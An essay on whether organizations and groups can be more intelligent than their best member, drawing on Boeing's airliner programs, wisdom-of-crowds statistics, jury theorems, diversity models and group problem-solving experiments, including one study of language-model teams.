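# Whether organizations can be more intelligent than their most capable members

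## What it means to be more intelligent than the best member

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, form judgements and make plans together. Psychologists have studied it mostly in small teams, by giving the same puzzles to groups and to people working alone, but firms, armies and states also do a great deal of thinking that no single member does. Such groups obviously get more done than an individual, but it is much less obvious that a group can out-think its most capable member. The answer seems to depend on the kind of task and on what "out-think" means.

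The question matters to the debate about artificial intelligence because organizations may be a precedent for superhuman machines. People have long built organizations that outperform single humans, and have long tried to control them. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* is one attempt to set out the comparison. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang and others disagree about how far the precedent applies to machines.

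Boeing's airliners provide evidence both for and against the idea that an organization can be more intelligent than its best member. At the peak of the program for the 777, which entered service in 1995, some 4,200 Boeing engineers at 13 sites worked on the aircraft, along with about 20,000 more at 545 suppliers, according to Design News (1996). The 777 has roughly three million parts. Boeing split the work among 238 teams, each responsible for a piece of the airframe or one of the aircraft's systems. Honeywell, which developed the avionics, wrote 800,000 lines of code. No engineer at Boeing could have designed the aircraft alone, and probably none understood all of it.

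For its next all-new airliner, the 787, Boeing left much more of the design and manufacture to outside suppliers. John Hart-Smith, a structural engineer at the company's highest technical rank, had argued against this policy in a paper he presented to colleagues in 2001. He expected it to raise Boeing's costs, pass the profits to the suppliers and leave the company less able to develop aircraft. By February 2011 the 787 was billions of dollars over budget and about three years late. The Los Angeles Times reported in *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing* (2011) that Jim Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, admitted the company had spent far more on recovering than it would have cost to keep key technologies closer to home. So although Boeing could design a better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, it seems to have chosen a worse strategy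 than Hart-Smith would have.

### The baselines

*Collective intelligence in teams* (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, 2022) describes two common standards for judging a group's performance. A group shows weak synergy if it does better than its average member, and strong synergy if it does better than its best member. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec and colleagues, 2014) notes that groups often struggle to achieve even weak synergy. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) also counts matching the best member as strong synergy. This is an easier test, because a group can match its best member by copying that member but has to contribute something more to do better.

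Researchers also compare a real group with a nominal group, meaning the same number of people working alone, whose results the experimenter combines afterwards. This separates the benefit of interaction from the benefit of having more people. In a Yale brainstorming experiment that Janssens and colleagues list, groups that talked produced fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Such a group might still produce more ideas than any one of its members, even though its members would have produced more in total by working separately.

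Unlike all of these standards, the "c-factor", a proposed general ability of groups, compares groups with one another. Researchers give many groups a variety of tasks and test whether groups that do well on one also do well on the rest. Janssens and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 1,356 groups that supports such a factor, as well as critics who could not reproduce it. Even if the c-factor is real, the group with the highest one could still do worse than its cleverest member.

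The choice makes a large difference. Pappu and colleagues put four language models of unequal strength into a team, let them discuss each question for four rounds and took the majority's final answer. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, the team got 28% right.

| Standard of comparison | Correct answers | The team's 28% is |
|---|---|---|
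| Majority vote of the four models answering separately | 14% | well above |
| Average of the four models | 17.6% | well above |
| Strongest single model (GPT-5) | 29% | about level |
| At least one of the four models correct | 47.5% | far below |

The team comfortably achieved weak synergy. It scored one question below GPT-5, which is not a meaningful difference in a sample of a hundred. It fell 41% short of the 47.5% standard, and Pappu and colleagues report this figure as the team's loss relative to its best member. Their "best member" is a different model from question to question, chosen using the answer key. Newer models have since overtaken all four, but this does not affect the arithmetic. The table also shows that the term "nominal group" is too vague unless one states how the experimenter combines the answers. Four models answering separately score 14% if they vote and 47.5% if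 an infallible judge picks the right answer whenever at least one model gives it.

### The best member picked afterwards

Counting a question as solved if anyone in the group solved it rewards luck. Suppose four people who know nothing guess independently at questions with four options. Each will get about a quarter right, but on about 68% of the questions (1 − 0.75⁴), at least one of them will be right. No way of organizing these people could reach 68%, because none of them can tell which guess is right.

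A milder version of the problem arises whenever an experimenter gives everyone a test and calls the top scorer the best member. Take six equally able people whose scores vary only by luck, along a normal curve. The expected top score among n such people, in standard deviations above the mean, is

n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ the chance of a score below x. For two people this comes to 0.56, for six to 1.27, and for thirty to 2.04. On a scale like that of IQ tests, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the "best" of the six leads by 19 points, though nobody is abler than anybody else and the expected lead on a second test is zero. A group that scored 15 points above its members' average would fail the test of strong synergy, yet none of its members could expect to reach that score again.

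Suppose that half of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences in ability and half from luck. On average, the top scorer of six then leads the group's average by 1.27 standard deviations on one test, but should lead by only about 0.63 on a second. The ablest member's true lead is about 0.90 on average, so one test often picks out the wrong person. A group that scored 1.0 above the average would therefore beat its ablest member's expected score, and would beat the top scorer from an earlier test by more, but would lose to whoever scored highest that day.

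For someone deciding whether to consult a group or a single person, the fair comparison is between the group and the member they would have picked as best beforehand. Experimenters can make this comparison by identifying the best member on one set of problems, then comparing that member with the group on another set. The best member picked afterwards is still a useful ceiling because, after allowing for lucky guesses, it gives a rough idea of how much a group could gain from better selection.

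The same caution applies to Hart-Smith. The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (March 2003), published before anyone knew how the 787 would turn out, quoted a Deutsche Bank analyst who called his paper "more of a rant than anything". Boeing's executives also had reasons for outsourcing. They wanted partners to share the development costs, and some of the foreign airlines that bought most of Boeing's aircraft demanded a share of the work for their own countries. Boeing employed thousands of engineers, so some were bound to hold whatever opinion later events favored. Hart-Smith did more than hold a lucky opinion, since he gave his reasons in advance and based them on the outsourcing he had seen on the DC-10 at Douglas Aircraft. But he looks like the company's shrewdest strategist because of the outcome, and nobody could have known this in 2001 from his rank as a structural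 engineer.

### Four ways to be better

Even with the baseline settled, a group can be better at some aspects of thinking and worse at others. Breadth is the range of problems that a person or group can handle. In an example from AI Impacts, a hospital treats many more kinds of illness than any doctor in it. Throughput is how much cognitive work gets finished in a given time. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, though no patient gets better therapy as a result. Latency is how long one piece of work takes from start to finish. Depth is the difficulty of the hardest single insight or decision that a person or group can produce.

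Adding people improves throughput, the amount of work done in a given time, much more than it improves latency, the time needed to finish one task. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group commentary on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The commentary also considers a theft of chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can respond as fast as any individual could, but only because managers worked out the procedures and incentives beforehand, perhaps over months or years. If the theft required new thinking at headquarters, the thief would leave before the company could respond.

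A group can do better on one measure and worse on another in the same task. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, had individuals and groups assign students to rooms under constraints, such as a rule that two particular students could not live next to each other. They made the task more complex by adding students, rooms and constraints. Groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one, but only on the complex versions. According to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the experiment, *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, the quality of the groups' solutions fell as complexity rose, but the gain in speed outweighed the loss. Whether these groups beat their best member therefore depends on how much one values speed relative to solution quality.

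Bostrom drew related distinctions for hypothetical machines in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster, which primarily reduces latency and also raises throughput. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is strong in throughput and breadth, because it does best on work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence has greater depth and can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. To count as a collective superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, as reproduced on the EA Forum, a system must vastly outperform every current cognitive system across many very general domains.

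AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, says companies come closest to the collective kind. It says they can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. The claim about the operating system is surely right, but the one about the physicists is a guess, because nobody can run the experiment. One reader replied that clever enough organization might produce depth, or even speed, from human-level minds.

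The Boeing 777 is mainly evidence that an organization can exceed its best member in breadth and throughput. In one year, 4,200 engineers do 4,200 years' worth of work, and they bring specialties that one person would need several lifetimes to learn. The aircraft's existence does not show whether any single decision in the program took deeper thinking than Boeing's best engineer could have managed.

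### Why deferring to the best member is no guarantee

A group can do at least as well as its most capable member by asking that person and adopting the answer, but only if the other members identify the right person, believe what they are told and act on it.

Identifying the best member is hard because, as the six test-takers illustrate, past success is a noisy measure of ability. It is even harder when demonstrability is low, meaning that someone with the right answer cannot easily show the others that it is right.

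A team may not believe its expert even when it knows who the expert is. Pappu and colleagues gave one model in a team of four the expert reasoning for a standard exercise, in which the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht. When nobody told the team which model was the expert, the team's error was 56% larger than the expert's alone. Naming the expert did not help, as the error was then 59% larger. In transcripts of a similar exercise about a crash on the Moon, the other models proposed compromises between the expert's ranking and their own. Discussion itself did little harm, since four models that all had the expert's information did about as well as one. Human teams apparently do match their expert in such exercises once they know who it is, so this failure may be limited to language models, or to the small ones in this experiment. Compromise also had a benefit,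 because the results hardly suffered when the researchers planted a saboteur in the team. A group that always follows its supposed expert lacks this protection if it has chosen the wrong member.

Boeing's managers did not follow Hart-Smith's advice in at least one dispute within his specialty. In the early 2000s he warned them against building the 787's fuselage from single-piece barrels, because joining the barrels perfectly would be very expensive. They told him not to interfere, as Gates recounts in *Ex-Boeing engineer, sidelined after a 787 critique, defends troubled plane* (2024). Boeing later put the cost of inspecting and reworking gaps at the joins, on aircraft it had already built, at $6.3 billion. But a rule of heeding expert dissenters would not have been simple to follow, because managers would have had to decide which engineer was best when two disagreed. In 2024 another Boeing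 engineer, Sam Salehpour, told the US Senate that the gaps could lead to a catastrophic accident. Hart-Smith reviewed the measurements and concluded that Salehpour was mistaken about the danger, but Salehpour stood by his position.

### Intelligence and power

Many of the things that only an organization can do have little to do with thinking. Janssens and colleagues describe individual intelligence as a mental capability that involves understanding complex ideas, reasoning about courses of action, planning and solving problems, which does not include having the means to carry out a plan. During development of the 777, which cost an estimated $5 billion, Boeing laid its own data cable across the Pacific to share computer files with its Japanese partners. A single engineer could have thought of the cable but could not have paid for it. Money also makes bad decisions harder to notice. When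 a supplier's fuselage plant was delaying the 787, Boeing spent about $1 billion in 2009 to take over the plant. A company that can afford such a rescue may survive errors that would ruin a poorer company with better judgment.

One way to separate an organization's intelligence from its resources is to imagine giving its best member the same budget, information and workforce, and to ask whether that person's decisions would be worse than the organization's. If they would be just as good, the organization's advantage lies in its resources. Manpower is harder to classify, because employees both think and carry out other people's ideas. The calculations of 4,200 engineers count as cognitive throughput, but riveting the fuselage does not. Similarly, a state's army may win with worse generals because it has ten times as many soldiers as its opponent.

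## Averaging, voting and picking the best idea

Members of a group can pool what they know without talking to each other. Someone can collect their separate answers and average them, count them as votes, or pick the best one. Each method can beat the group's best member, but under different conditions.

### Averaging

The best-known example is a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. Entrants guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrected small errors in the published figures using Galton's worksheets. The dressed ox weighed 1,197 pounds. The median of the 787 usable entries was 1,208 pounds, and the mean was exactly 1,197.

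One entrant also guessed 1,197, so the mean only tied with the best individual. The median, which Galton preferred, was probably further off than the guesses of dozens of entrants. But nobody could have identified the winner beforehand, and individual guesses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 62 pounds. If the errors were independent and not biased in one direction, the mean of 787 such guesses would typically miss by about 2 pounds (62/√787), which hardly any butcher could have matched reliably. However, Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied to Galton that the crowd had relevant expertise, since most entrants in such competitions were probably butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle.

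An average beats the average member almost automatically, as a piece of algebra shows:

(mean guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − mean guess)².

The last term measures how much the guesses differ. Unless everyone gives the same answer, the crowd's squared error is smaller than its members' average squared error. This guarantees weak synergy, but not strong synergy. If two judges make independent errors, and the worse judge's errors are typically r times as large as the better judge's, the error variance of their average is (1 + r²)/4 times the better judge's. The average therefore beats the better judge only if r is below √3, or about 1.73. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the limit falls to about 1.46.

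Correlation matters even more in a large crowd. Suppose that n judges have errors with the same variance σ², that the errors average out to zero in the long run, and that any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the mean of n judges has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. The second term shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first does not, because it comes from mistakes that the judges share. Since the mean of m independent judges has variance σ²/m, an unlimited crowd is only as accurate as 1/ρ independent judges. At ρ = 0.3, ten judges are as accurate as 2.7 independent ones, and adding a million more raises that only to about 3.3. At that correlation, a single person whose typical error is less than 55% (√0.3) of everyone else's would beat a crowd of any size.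 The formula also leaves out any bias shared by all the judges, which averaging does not reduce.

In practice the best judge is rarely that much better, and is hard to identify. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) compared averaging with following whoever had the best record so far. It used 40 sets of estimates from laboratory experiments, of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators by professional economists.

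| Method | Reduction in error, experiments | Reduction in error, economists |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best judge on the last question | 12% | 15% |
| Follow the best judge on the whole record | 25% | 10% |
| Average everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Average a few of the best on the whole record (2 to 10 judges) | 42% | 24% |

The reductions are relative to the average judge's error. Averaging everyone beat the judge with the best overall record in 27 of the 40 experimental datasets and for all six economic indicators. Small crowds of good judges did at least as well as the full crowd. They keep some of the benefit of expertise without relying on one person, and under the formula above, three judges are enough for two-thirds of the possible reduction in variance, whatever the correlation.

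Mannes and colleagues also give an example of how poorly a forecaster's record can predict later accuracy. Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 economists in a Wall Street Journal survey for the second half of 2005. For the next half-year, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd. Still, the members identified as best in hindsight can beat the average. Over 24 surveys of interest-rate forecasts, the average forecast of 11 economists was more accurate than all but three of them.

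People tend to underrate averaging. When Mannes and colleagues described five forecasters whose typical errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, most respondents expected the average of the five forecasts to be off by 30. It would be off by that much only if all the forecasters erred in the same direction.

### Voting

When a question has two possible answers, a group can vote. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the first theorem about how reliable such votes are in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it concerns majority votes and rests on simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. In the standard version, each of n voters (n being odd) has the same chance p of being right, and they err independently. The chance that the majority is right is

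Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.

If each voter is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with eleven and about 98% with 101. The group is therefore more accurate than any of its members.

Voting is less likely to beat a group's best member when that member is much better than the rest. If two members are right 60% of the time and the third 90% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the third. It takes about 40 independent voters at 60% to match one person at 90%. A group that knows how reliable everyone is can do better by giving each vote a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. The 90% member's vote then carries the same weight as 5.4 votes from 60% members. The expert should therefore decide when there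 are five or fewer weaker colleagues, but six who all disagree with the expert should prevail.

Voting can also magnify incompetence. If each of the 101 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Voting can also reduce accuracy when there are more than two options. The four language models in Pappu and colleagues' experiment did worse by voting than their individual average, presumably because wrong answers often outvoted the one model that was right.

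Shared errors limit how accurate voting can be. Suppose the public evidence is misleading on a fifth of all questions, so that each voter is right only 40% of the time on those and 65% of the time on the rest. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority vote of 101 people is now right only about 80% of the time, and a million voters would do no better, because the majority gets nearly all the questions with misleading evidence wrong. One person who was right 85% of the time would be more accurate than the group.

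This example also illustrates a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions. The voters are independent only if we hold the evidence fixed, and then they are no longer competent on every question. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that this sort of tension is fundamental. They think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, but they defend the weaker conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. This seems right, but a group can become more reliable as it grows without ever becoming as reliable as its best member.

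### Picking the best idea

Averages and votes are not much use for inventing a strategy or a design, but a group can ask everyone for an idea and keep the best one. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, simulated this by drawing the quality of each person's idea at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. He said that the best of 100 ideas would average about 125, and the best of 1,000 about 135. These figures are too low for that distribution and fit a standard deviation nearer 10. With a standard deviation of 20, the results are as follows:

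| Number of people | Best idea, if the group can recognize it | Idea chosen by an unreliable judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 | 115 |
| 100 | 150 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 132 |
| 7 billion | 228 | 164 |

The best idea improves slowly as a group grows because very good ideas are rare under a normal curve. The chance of an idea more than x standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). The best of n ideas lies about where this chance equals 1/n, and solving for x gives a lead of roughly σ√(2 ln n). This formula somewhat overestimates the lead for groups of ordinary size, but it correctly shows that the gains shrink. Going from 100 people to 1,000 adds 15 points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 12.

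The shape of the curve matters a great deal, and Miles had no evidence that the quality of ideas follows a normal curve. If it had a much heavier tail, so that the chance of an idea better than x fell as 1/x², the best idea would become about ten times as good with every hundredfold increase in people, and large groups would look much more impressive.

Even under the normal curve, the group's best idea is better on average than any one member's single idea, provided that the members are equally able. But one member who had 100 independent ideas would do as well as 100 members with one idea each. In the terms of the previous section, the group gains throughput rather than depth. If an expert's ideas average 140, the best of three would average 157, which beats the best idea from 100 ordinary people. Miles concluded that such a team will never have an idea that no human could have.

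His simulation also assumes that ideas are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.3, the best of 100 falls from 150 to 142.

A more serious problem, which Miles also raised, is that somebody has to recognize the best idea. The last column of the table is for a judge whose ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, which halves the lead of the chosen idea. Such a judge, choosing among ideas from all of humanity, would do about as well as a perfect judge choosing among a thousand. Some solutions are easy to check, such as the key to a cipher. But Miles pointed out that judging from the blueprints whether a rocket will explode takes much the same skill as designing one that will not. On problems like the rocket, the group may be little better than its best judge. *The more the merrier*, a study of groups whose members worked separately, likewise found that large groups may be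 no better on complex problems when the right answer is hard to demonstrate.

### Pairs who share their confidence

One easy way to decide whose answer to use is to ask how sure each person is. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) tested this on pairs of people looking at faint images. Two displays, each with six striped patches, flashed one after the other, and one patch in one of the displays had slightly more contrast than the rest. Each person said which display had that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, by how steeply their answers changed with the difference in contrast, and compared the pairs' results with four predictions.

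| What the two people share | Predicted sensitivity of the pair | Compared with the better member |
|---|---|---|
| Their choices, with a coin toss if they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | Never better |
| Their choices, once they have learned whom to follow | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | The same |
| Their choices and their confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | Better if the two are similar |
| Everything they saw and how reliable it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) | Always better |

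The third prediction fitted best. In this model, a person's confidence is the strength of what they saw divided by their usual level of noise, so each person's confidence carries one unit of noise. The sum of two confidences has √2 units of noise and a signal proportional to s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the members' sensitivities. A weak observer therefore adds as much noise as a strong one but much less signal. The pair does better than its stronger member only if (s₁ + s₂)/√2 exceeds the larger sensitivity, so the weaker member needs more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger one's sensitivity. Two equal members gain the most, and their joint sensitivity is about 41% higher than either has alone.

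In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar ability did better than their better members. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to one person's images on some trials. The gain disappeared, and most pairs below the predicted limit did worse than their better member. In the third, people could see each other's choices but not discuss them, and the gain disappeared even though they learned the right answer after every trial. In the fourth, they could discuss their choices but never learned the right answer, and the gain returned.

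Sharing confidence therefore helps, but it does not protect a group from a much weaker member who sounds equally sure. People also don't always need to talk, since taking the more confident person's answer produces the same benefit in this task, according to the Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin*. It also describes an experiment by Allison Brennan and Jim Enns in which pairs of friends searched crowded pictures for objects. The pairs were faster than a statistical combination of their separate efforts would predict, and closer friends gained more, so in other tasks working together can do better than combining separate efforts.

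### Whether diversity beats ability

All these methods work better when members make different mistakes, so choosing the most capable individuals may not produce the best group. Hong and Page (2004) made this argument with a simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They placed 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 in a circle and had simple programs, or "agents", search for high ones. Each agent could try three jumps, for example of 1, 4 and 11 places, and moved whenever a jump led to a higher value. When it could no longer find a higher value, the next agent took over from there, and the group stopped when no member could improve the result.

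In one typical run, the best agent averaged 87.3 working alone. Over 50 runs, groups of the ten best agents averaged 92.6 and groups of ten random agents averaged 94.5. The best agents tended to use the same jumps, so they got stuck in the same places.

Both kinds of group easily beat the best individual, but the model's assumptions favor groups. Every agent can tell at once whether a new point is better, so nobody rejects a good idea or accepts a bad one. The individual also has only three jumps, while the members of a group can have all twelve between them.

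Hong and Page also proved that, for some group size and some larger pool of candidates, a group drawn at random from the pool beats the same number of the pool's top performers. They assumed that no agent always finds the best solution, that every other solution can be improved by at least one agent, and that one agent is better than all the rest.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability*, objected that the theorem was false as stated, because it did not account for ties between solutions, and trivial once corrected. She illustrated the proof with six agents and a die. A group picked by fifty rolls will almost certainly include every agent, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. Ten thousand rolls will pick the best agent more than fifty times, so the "fifty best" are all copies of that agent and do no better than one copy. An employer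 cannot hire fifty copies of an applicant, so the theorem has no bearing on hiring. Thompson also reran the simulation and found that the groups with the highest diversity scores did worse than typical random groups, so she concluded that the benefit came from randomness rather than diversity.

Defenders of Hong and Page could easily answer the problem of ties, because a further condition removes it. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a reply to Thompson, calls her criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but finds value in her discussion of randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* rejects that part of her argument too. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) explain why Thompson's test went wrong. It used Hong and Page's own diversity score, which treats the jumps 1, 2, 3 and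 3, 1, 2 as completely different because the order differs. Groups that Grim and colleagues built to cover as many different jumps as possible clearly beat random ones.

So Thompson seems to have been wrong about randomness, but her complaint that the theorem offers no guidance on real groups holds. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof and make much the same complaint. They also found that in nearly half of the simulation's random groups, the members together had all twelve jumps, so these groups won by trying almost everything.

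Ability also means very little on a circle of random values, since an agent that does well on one circle has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues reproduced the original result, with random groups beating groups of top performers in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They then made neighboring values more alike, so that skill carried over from one problem to another, and the top performers did slightly better than the random groups. When the researchers allowed a wider range of jumps, the random groups did better again.

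Mayo-Wilson draws the modest conclusion from Hong and Page's work that choosing the best individuals does not necessarily produce the best group. This holds even for two judges, since a second expert who repeats the first one's mistakes adds nothing. How much ability an employer should give up for variety depends on how much the candidates' errors overlap and how well their skill carries over to new problems. Hong and Page's simulations cannot show either for a real team.

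## When groups beat their best member in experiments

Averages and votes combine answers that people reached separately. People who work on a problem together can correct each other and build on each other's ideas. Psychologists have tested for almost a century whether this lets a group outperform its best member. The results vary widely between tasks, and much of the variation seems to depend on how easily people can recognize a right answer.

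### Shaw's puzzles

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to students in a social psychology class. Twenty-one students worked alone and the rest formed five groups of four. In one puzzle, three couples had to cross a river in a boat that held three people. Only the husbands could row, and no wife could be with another man unless her husband was there. In another, three missionaries and three cannibals had to cross two at a time, and the cannibals could never outnumber the missionaries. The third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

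The groups solved 8 of their 15 puzzles (53%), while the individuals solved 5 of 63 (8%). Shaw credited the interaction within the groups. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, offered a simpler explanation, which is that four people are more likely than one to include somebody who can solve the puzzle. If each person has a chance p of solving it alone, the chance that at least one of n people can solve it is

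1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If four people each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The group can achieve this success rate without its members helping each other, as long as it adopts the solver's answer.

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Prediction for groups | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples | 14% (3 of 21) | 46% | 60% (3 of 5) |
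| Missionaries and cannibals | 0% (0 of 21) | 0% | 60% (3 of 5) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 10% (2 of 21) | 33% | 40% (2 of 5) |

The model fits the results for the couples puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi well enough, given that there were only five groups, but it doesn't fit those for the missionaries puzzle. No individual solved that puzzle, so the model predicts that no group would. Lorge and Solomon put the probability of so large a gap between prediction and result arising by chance at about 3%.

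A group that follows the formula solves a puzzle whenever at least one member could solve it alone, and never otherwise, so on any single puzzle it only matches its best member. Over a series of puzzles it may do better than any one member, because different people may solve different puzzles. If each of four people can solve 30% of the puzzles, independently of the others, the group solves 76%. But if one member can solve everything that the others can, the group does only as well as that member. Two of Shaw's groups solved all three puzzles, and no individual solved more than one.

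A group can solve a puzzle that would defeat every member only if its members combine partial insights or catch each other's errors. Lorge and Solomon built a second model for partial insights, in which a puzzle has two stages. In the couples puzzle, the solver must first realize that the boat should carry just one couple, although it holds three people. The remaining steps are repetitive. Suppose that 15% of people can manage both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A random group of four will include someone who can do the whole puzzle 48% of the time, and its members will together be able to do both stages 61% of the time. In Shaw's experiment 60% of groups succeeded, but Lorge and Solomon picked the percentages to fit her data, so the match shows only that pooling could explain the result. They also suggested that groups might have learned more than individuals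 from one puzzle to the next.

Pooling partial insights could make a large difference. If about 55% of people can solve each of two unrelated stages of a puzzle, about 30% can solve the whole puzzle alone (0.55² ≈ 0.3). A group of four will then succeed 92% of the time if its members combine their insights, compared with 76% if one member has to solve both stages.

Shaw's evidence on errors is weaker than it looks. Thirteen of the 21 individuals got the first move of the couples puzzle wrong, and none of the five groups did. But if each member of a four-person group had the same chance of error as the individuals, all four would get it wrong only 15% of the time. There was therefore a 45% chance that every group would include someone who knew the right move.

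Later tests gave little support to the idea that interaction helps. In a 1962 thesis, Ronald Hoppe concluded that the Lorge–Solomon model explained why groups did better without assuming any benefit from interaction. On one complex problem, his groups of three did better than individuals, but pairs did not. The pairs did much worse than the model predicted, so the partners apparently hindered each other. James Davis had compared real groups with mathematically pooled results of people who worked alone, and there too interaction seemed to hinder problem solving.

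### Recognizing the right answer

The Lorge–Solomon formula assumes that a group accepts the right answer as soon as one member has it. Psychologists call this rule "truth wins". In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions under which an answer is demonstrable:

- The members share a system for stating and judging answers, such as arithmetic.
- The problem contains enough information for a solution within that system.
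- Members who have not found the answer know the system well enough to recognize it when someone proposes it.
- The member who has found the answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Shaw's puzzles meet all four conditions, since anyone can check each crossing against the rules. Ranking survival items after a crash on the Moon does not meet all four, because people who know little about the Moon cannot tell whether an expert's ranking is better than their own.

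When answers are harder to demonstrate, a lone member who is right may need an ally before the group will listen. Under this rule, "truth supported wins", the group succeeds only if at least two members have the answer, and the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

With p = 0.3, a group of four now succeeds 35% of the time instead of 76%. A group of three succeeds 22% of the time, so any of its members would do better alone.

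A group that needs two correct members to reach the right answer performs at the level of its second-best member. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked groups of four to infer a hidden rule. The groups were as good as the second-best of four separate individuals at proposing the correct rule, but as good as the best at avoiding implausible ones. This is probably because errors are easier to demonstrate than correct answers in such problems. A single counterexample proves a rule wrong, but a rule that fits every example so far may still be mistaken.

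A group that cannot check answers can still try to work out which member to trust. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* tested this with 333 students, who did the Moon exercise alone and then in groups of about four. Some groups received an analogy that suggested identifying the best member. On average, these groups outscored their best member by about 3 points, while groups that chose their own way of deciding scored 1 to 2 points below theirs. But scores in each condition had a standard deviation of about 10 points, and there were only about 80 groups. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the analogy helped than that the groups exceeded their best members.

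### Letters and numbers

The clearest evidence that a group can beat its best member comes from a code-breaking problem that Laughlin and his colleagues devised. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in a random order, and the solvers must work out the code in as few trials as possible. On each trial they propose an equation, receive the answer in letters, and then test one guess about which digit a letter stands for.

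Suppose that A is 7, B is 5, C is 1 and D is 2, and a group asks for A + B. The experimenter answers CD. Two different digits add up to at most 17, so C must be 1. The group guesses that D is 2 and is told that this is correct. A and B must therefore add up to 12, which leaves only 3 and 9, 4 and 8, or 5 and 7. The group can now propose a full code or go on to another trial. A longer equation can reveal more. The ten digits add up to 45, so asking for the sum of all ten letters reveals which letters stand for 4 and 5.

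This problem is ideal for a group. People easily miss a deduction or make a mistake, but once somebody points it out, the others can check it by arithmetic.

*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), by Laughlin and three colleagues, compared groups of two to five people with equal numbers of people working alone. Groups of three, four and five proposed more complex equations and needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006) reports that 760 students took part and that pairs did no better than the best of two individuals. Groups of four and five had no advantage over groups of three.

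Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found the same pattern among 90 other students. They allowed up to ten trials and counted a failure as eleven trials.

| Solvers | Average number of trials |
|---|---|
| Groups of three | 6.7 |
| Best of three individuals | 8.5 |
| Pairs | 8.9 |
| Best of two individuals | 8.9 |
| All individuals | 9.7 |

Wiley and Jensen identified the "best" individual from results on the same problem, so this person had the benefit of any luck. Even in this demanding comparison, the groups of three finished almost two trials sooner.

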